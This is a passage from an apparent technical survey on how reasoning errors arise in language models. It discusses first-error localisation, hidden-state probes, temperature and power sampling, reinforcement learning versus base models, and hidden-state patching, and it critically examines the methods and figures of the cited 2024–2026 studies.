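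*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) found that instruction tuning made both answers and probes less accurate on a grammar test, which involved identifying who is to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". Qwen3-0.6B's answer accuracy fell from 59.4% to 51.0%, and its best probe's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.3%. For Llama-3.2-1B, answer accuracy fell from 57.3% to 51.0% and probe accuracy from 81.2% to 62.5%. Lu and colleagues conclude that tuning harmed Qwen's answers more than its representations. This holds for relative losses (14% against 11%), but in percentage points the probe lost more in both models. The test had only 48 sentences, so a single sentence accounts for about two percentage points.

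## Multi-step reasoning: where errors begin and what other sampling rules recover

In most cases so far, a model computed one short answer from a fixed prompt. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token it picks becomes input for later ones, so one bad choice can change all later hidden states. An error can therefore begin in the readout, or in the random draw that picks a token, and then affect later representations.

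Suppose a model has to subtract 3 from 16 and double the result. After "16 − 3 =" it gives "13" a probability of 0.8 and "12" a probability of 0.2, but the sampling rule draws "12". The model then doubles 12 correctly and answers 24 instead of 26. Its hidden states favoured the right number when the error occurred, but by the end they represent a problem about 12. A probe for 26 would probably fail there, and a researcher who looked only at the end would blame the representation. When a model reasons in writing, researchers have to find the first wrong token before asking what caused it.

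### Heads that promote the wrong token

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for first errors in seven tasks that could be made longer without changing the skill involved, such as long multiplication and counting objects. One or two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the decline in accuracy on longer problems. In a task that required tracking 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. Accuracy can fall on longer problems even if each step is no harder, because the model has more chances to make the same mistake. At a constant error rate of 1% per step, 61% of 50-step solutions would be free of errors.

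When Qwen2.5-7B picked a wrong token, the right one usually still ranked high. Li and colleagues applied the logit lens to two of the attention heads (the parallel units of a layer's attention) that contribute most to the answer. In those heads, the wrong token had an average rank of 2.47 and the right one 4.33.

They then switched off one head at a time. Removing any one of four heads, three in the first layer and one about halfway up the network, raised the right token's probability by about 0.6 on average. After such a repair, 14 of the 15 heads that mattered most for the prediction were the same as in predictions that were right from the start. The model therefore already had heads that could produce the right token, but signals from other heads overrode them. These interfering heads act early, unlike the block suspected in the counting experiments, which was near the output. The error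 therefore arises while the model is still building its representation, although a trace of the right token remains in the later layers.

Li and colleagues trained a small model to select which heads to remove to repair errors during generation, and triggered it whenever the main model's uncertainty about the next token was unusually high. Averaged over the seven tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 48.5%, or to 61.3% when an oracle marked the wrong tokens. The oracle figure is harder to interpret, because changing a token known to be wrong can do no harm. In the stronger Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.1%, or to 86.1% with the oracle.

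Banning the model's chosen token and sampling another helped only slightly on one task and hurt performance on two others, so removing a head seems to do more than force a different token. However, a ban always changes the token, even when the uncertainty trigger has flagged a correct one by mistake, whereas removing a head can leave a correct token unchanged.

### Early mistakes and late points of no return

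In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined when errors begin. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to competition maths problems and split them into short segments. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, and people checked its judgments. More than 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning fell in the first 30% of the solution. The model's uncertainty about the next token rose sharply at these switches. When the researchers sampled new continuations from the last valid segment, at least one continuation reached the right answer for more than 20% of the failed solutions.

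Errors appear early partly because failed solutions were much longer than successful ones, and most of the extra text came after the error. An error in segment 20 is halfway through a 40-segment solution but only a fifth of the way through a 100-segment one. Starting again from the question would also solve some of these problems, so the 20% doesn't show that the first invalid segment was decisive.

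Zhu and colleagues also built a method for repairing errors. When uncertainty jumps at the start of a new segment, the model tries three short continuations, two of which begin with "Wait," or "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the lowest average uncertainty. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. It also cuts reasoning short if the model writes "Wait" in the last fifth of its token allowance. Without that rule, accuracy was only 53.0%, so most of the gain depended on finishing in time. Dropping any one of the three continuations lowered accuracy by less, between 2.7 and 5.5 points.

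*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) places the decisive step much later. The researchers had the model continue each failed solution several times from many points, and defined the decisive step as the one from which the success rate never again exceeds 10%. The median decisive step came 70% of the way through the solution for Qwen3-4B and 75% for Qwen3-8B. The two results are compatible, because a model that makes an early mistake may still be able to notice and correct it many steps later.

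The later figure may also be too late. Suppose the true chance of success is 5% from every point in a solution. With eight attempts per point, about a third of the points would show at least one success by chance, a measured rate of 12.5% or more. The last of these points would determine the decisive step, which would usually fall near the end of the solution. Subhnil and colleagues reduced this problem by making 16 attempts at some points.

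Fewer than half of the failed solutions either had a decisive step or stayed recoverable to the end. In the rest, the success rate never exceeded 10%, even when starting from the question alone, so their failure can't be attributed to any single step.

### Predicting failure from hidden states

If the outcome depended mainly on a few token choices, the hidden states before the first generated token should predict it poorly. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict whether a model's step-by-step solution to a maths problem would be correct, using the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. For comparison, they trained a BERT-based classifier on the text alone. Half of the solutions in each set were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

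| | Text only | Hidden state before the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, olympiad problems | 69.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-7B, algebra (AQuA) | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Mistral-7B, olympiad problems | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probe did better in all six comparisons, but only by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points, and with 1,000 test questions the smallest differences could be due to chance. In five of the six, using the text alone achieved most of the probe's improvement over guessing, presumably because hard problems can be recognized from the text.

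The models also had to stop after 512 tokens, and Llama's solutions to olympiad problems averaged 402 tokens, so many of them were probably cut off. A probe that detects which problems need long solutions could predict these failures without detecting any reasoning errors.

Subhnil and colleagues found a similarly small advantage for a probe that used the states of the whole written solution. It predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUC of 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

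The probe often mistook solutions that a single step had ruined for successful ones. For the 8B model, it predicted success for 81% of them, compared with 47% of the failed solutions that had stayed recoverable throughout. This fits the subtraction example, where the wrong number becomes part of the input and later hidden states can look like those of a sound solution. However, a second probe, which read the same hidden states but was trained on how often continuations succeeded, rated the recoverable failures as more likely to succeed than the ruined ones. Which kind of failure looks more like success therefore depends on how researchers train the probe.

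Locating the decisive step was harder still. A simple rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through a solution did at least as well as every individual probe the researchers tested. Only an average of five probes beat it, and only under one of two training settings. This is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the small number of attempts at each point makes the labels noisy. The researchers also recorded the final step's hidden state at the wrong position, in an earlier step, for about half of the solutions.

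### How the sampling rule changes the result

The sampling rule can cause errors even when the hidden states and the output probabilities stay the same. Greedy choice always takes the most likely token, while random sampling usually adjusts the probabilities first with a temperature T:

new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likely tokens, and as T approaches 0 the rule becomes greedy choice.

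Repeated sampling draws several complete answers. If each has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call the average of this figure over many problems pass@k. A majority vote also uses k answers but returns the most frequent one.

Suppose a question has a single-token answer. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, one wrong answer 0.6, and three other wrong answers 0.1 each. The same output probabilities then lead to very different results:

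| Sampling rule | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0 |
| One sample at temperature 1 | 0.10 |
| One sample at temperature 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Majority vote over 32 samples | almost 0 |
| At least one right answer in 32 samples, temperature 1 | 0.97 |
| At least one right answer in 32 samples, temperature 0.5 | 0.56 |

Among 32 samples at temperature 1, we would expect about 19 copies of the common wrong answer and three of the right one. Drawing more samples increases both the chance that a majority vote fails and the chance that at least one sample contains the right answer.

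It is doubtful that the model knew this answer. The 0.97 is the chance that at least one of 32 samples is right, and someone with the answer key still has to pick out that sample. A model choosing blindly among ten options would also give the right one a probability of 0.1 and succeed just as often in 32 attempts. In the example, the right answer is no more likely than three of the wrong ones, so the output probabilities don't favour it over them. Better evidence of knowledge would be the model picking the right answer out of its own samples without the key, or giving that answer a higher probability than equally plausible alternatives.

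For a problem with several steps, a 0.1 probability of a correct answer may also mean that one in ten solutions starts with a good method, after which the model nearly always succeeds. In that case, the model can carry out the method but rarely starts with it. Researchers could test this by fixing the good first step and sampling only the rest.

### Sharpening whole solutions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), Wang and Zhou started answers with each of the most likely first tokens, rather than only the top one, and then continued greedily. Some continuations worked through the problem step by step without being prompted to. The models tended to be more confident in the final answers of these step-by-step continuations.

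Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied the idea to complete solutions. They aim to sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole solution to a power α, such as 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This resembles sampling at a low temperature, but temperature adjusts the probabilities one token at a time, without accounting for what could follow each token.

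For example, suppose a solution can start with step A, which has probability 0.4 and always leads to the same solution, or step B, which has probability 0.6 and leads to two different solutions with an overall probability of 0.3 each. Greedy choice starts with B and misses the most likely solution. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 favors B even more, because it weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so B is chosen 84% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so A is chosen 61% of the time.

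No one can list all possible solutions, so Karan and Du draw from the power distribution approximately, with a method called Metropolis–Hastings. It picks a random position in a draft, has the model rewrite everything from there, and then decides whether to keep the new version. If the rewrites come from the model's ordinary probabilities, the method always keeps a version that is at least as likely as the old one. It keeps a less likely one with probability

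(new probability / old probability)^(α − 1)

With α = 4, if a rewrite is half as likely as the text it would replace, the procedure keeps it one time in eight. The procedure uses no answer key or further training.

Karan and Du report that, on the 500 maths problems in MATH500, a single answer from this sampler was nearly as accurate as one from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and that it was more accurate on some tasks outside the training domain, such as programming. This would suggest that the base model already gave good solutions higher probability than bad ones, and that ordinary sampling did not use this.

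Later tests limit the claim. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on newer models and added problems from AIME, a harder competition.

| Accuracy | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, greedy choice | 71.8% | 74.6% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 71.1% | 76.0% | 9.6% | 20.8% |
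| Base model, power sampling | 73.5% | 78.5% | 13.8% | 20.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 84.4% | 89.3% | 22.9% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points but stayed far below reinforcement learning. With eight attempts per problem, the 4B model solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling, so power sampling mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On AIME, it was no better than greedy decoding overall.

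The AIME result may partly reflect the sampler rather than the power distribution. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition. A better approximation of the power distribution might avoid these failures. Other researchers have since improved the sampler. *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark and ran 7 to 40 times faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* reports that its single answers on maths, programming and general questions are at least as accurate as those from reinforcement learning, and that it runs more than ten times faster than the original method. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites mainly at the few positions where the model is uncertain, because that is mainly where the power distribution differs from the model's ordinary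 output.

### Many attempts and a few borrowed tokens

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching correct final answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after this training to find out whether it adds abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. The base models produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts and caught up with the trained versions as the number of attempts, k, grew.

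With so many attempts, a model may well reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 128 attempts 12% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore also checked maths solutions by hand and used programming tasks, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests. Guessing remains a concern in studies that check only final answers. Subhnil and colleagues note that Wen and colleagues found base models reaching right answers through invalid arguments.

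An average success rate is also a poor guide to how many problems a model can solve given several attempts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B solved 10% of 120 AIME problems per attempt before reinforcement learning. If its chance had been 10% on every problem, it would have solved 81% of them within 16 attempts. It solved only 30% within 16 attempts, so its successes came mostly from a small group of problems. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19.3% per attempt and 40% within 16 attempts.

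To find out where this gain came from, Zhang and colleagues ran both models side by side. The base model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, they inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. Average accuracies on the 120 problems were:

| | Accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
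| The same start, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| The trained model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

So the base model could do most of the reasoning once a few borrowed tokens had set its direction. Those tokens also nearly doubled the average length of its solutions, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens.

The third row helps separate errors caused by random sampling from errors in how the base model ranks tokens. Taking the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement removes the randomness there, but this added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening word, while using the trained model's choices added 5.2. Most of the base model's errors at these points therefore came from ranking a worse token first, which less random sampling would not have corrected. The base model's hidden states may have contained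 the information needed for the better choice, or reinforcement learning may have taught the trained model to compute something new. Probing the base model at these positions for the trained model's choice would help distinguish these explanations.

### Hidden states taken from written steps

Another way to test what a model has computed is to transfer hidden states from its written reasoning to a run in which it must answer at once. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) does this with grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of them step by step and 8.7% directly. The researchers took the hidden state at one token of the written solution, patched it into the same layer at the end of the direct prompt, and let the model continue. For 99.5% of the questions, including most of those the model had got wrong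 step by step, at least one patch led to the right answer.

That figure comes from a search that tried nearly 3,000 patches for a typical question and used the answer key to identify the successful ones. Random vectors of the same length still worked in 20.7% of the cases where a real state had worked. The real states clearly matter, but a success somewhere in the search doesn't mean the model had the answer.

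After a patch, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full steps. When it gave only a final answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, little better than the 8.7% for the direct prompt. The successful patches therefore mostly worked by getting the model to start reasoning rather than by supplying a finished result.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the states that had produced the right answer when patched in and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction and let the model answer.

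| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step answer | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated towards the average of the failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated towards the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The rotated models wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, about a tenth as many as step-by-step answers used. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that for most questions, some direction leads to the right answer, and that written reasoning is not the shortest way to reach it.

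But the researchers needed the right answer to sort the states, so each direction depends on the answer key. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, the successful states are those that make the model output "yes". A direction built from them can push the model towards "yes" without any reasoning about the question. The fourth row supports this explanation, because the failed states drove average accuracy down to 9% and 16%, as if they carried specific wrong answers. Several of the tasks have only two possible answers, so states that merely lacked useful information should have left accuracy on those tasks near 50%.

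The method also did not improve accuracy without the answer key. Accuracy stayed about the same when the directions were averaged over a task, and when a trained model predicted each direction from the direct prompt. A useful control would build directions for a wrong answer in the same way. If they produced that answer just as reliably, the results would show that one hidden state can control the output, but not that the model had worked out the right answer.

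The control matters less for arithmetic, where the answer can be any number and the rotated model still wrote out short calculations. Llama used 39 tokens on the grade-school problems, compared with 179 in its ordinary step-by-step solutions. The direction seems to have started a shorter calculation.

### Added computation or a repaired readout

Written steps could help a model express an answer it has already found, or the model could need them to find the answer. We have good reason to expect the second, because a model has a fixed number of layers and can perform only a limited number of dependent operations before it picks a token. After writing down an intermediate result, it can start again from the first layer with that result as input.

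If so, steps should help most when an answer depends on a series of intermediate results, and they do. In the 25-task study, Llama answered 0.4% of multi-step arithmetic questions correctly without steps and 66% with them, but steps lowered its accuracy from 63% to 53% when it had to choose a film similar to four others. This comparison can't rule out a readout problem that is worse in arithmetic.

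A probe could test this more directly by predicting the answer itself, rather than whether the model will succeed, from the last hidden state before the first reasoning step. If that state already encodes the answer, a new threshold or linear readout should also recover much of the benefit of reasoning. In the logic task, a new threshold recovered most of that benefit, but extended reasoning raised accuracy further.

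A second test is to change the written steps. Replacing an intermediate result with a wrong number should make little difference if the model has already computed its answer, but the final answer should follow the wrong number if the model uses the written steps to compute it. On factual questions, replacing the steps with meaningless filler gave only part of the benefit of the real steps.

Cutting the reasoning short also helps distinguish the two accounts, since a model that had the answer from the start should not need the later steps. Afzal and colleagues found that models did slightly better when stopped partway than when they didn't reason at all, but worse than when they were allowed to finish. This result and the poor accuracy of patched models that answered at once suggest that written steps mostly add missing computation in arithmetic. In tasks with a few fixed options, a readout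 problem remains plausible, because a model may have enough information to choose the right option and still favour another.
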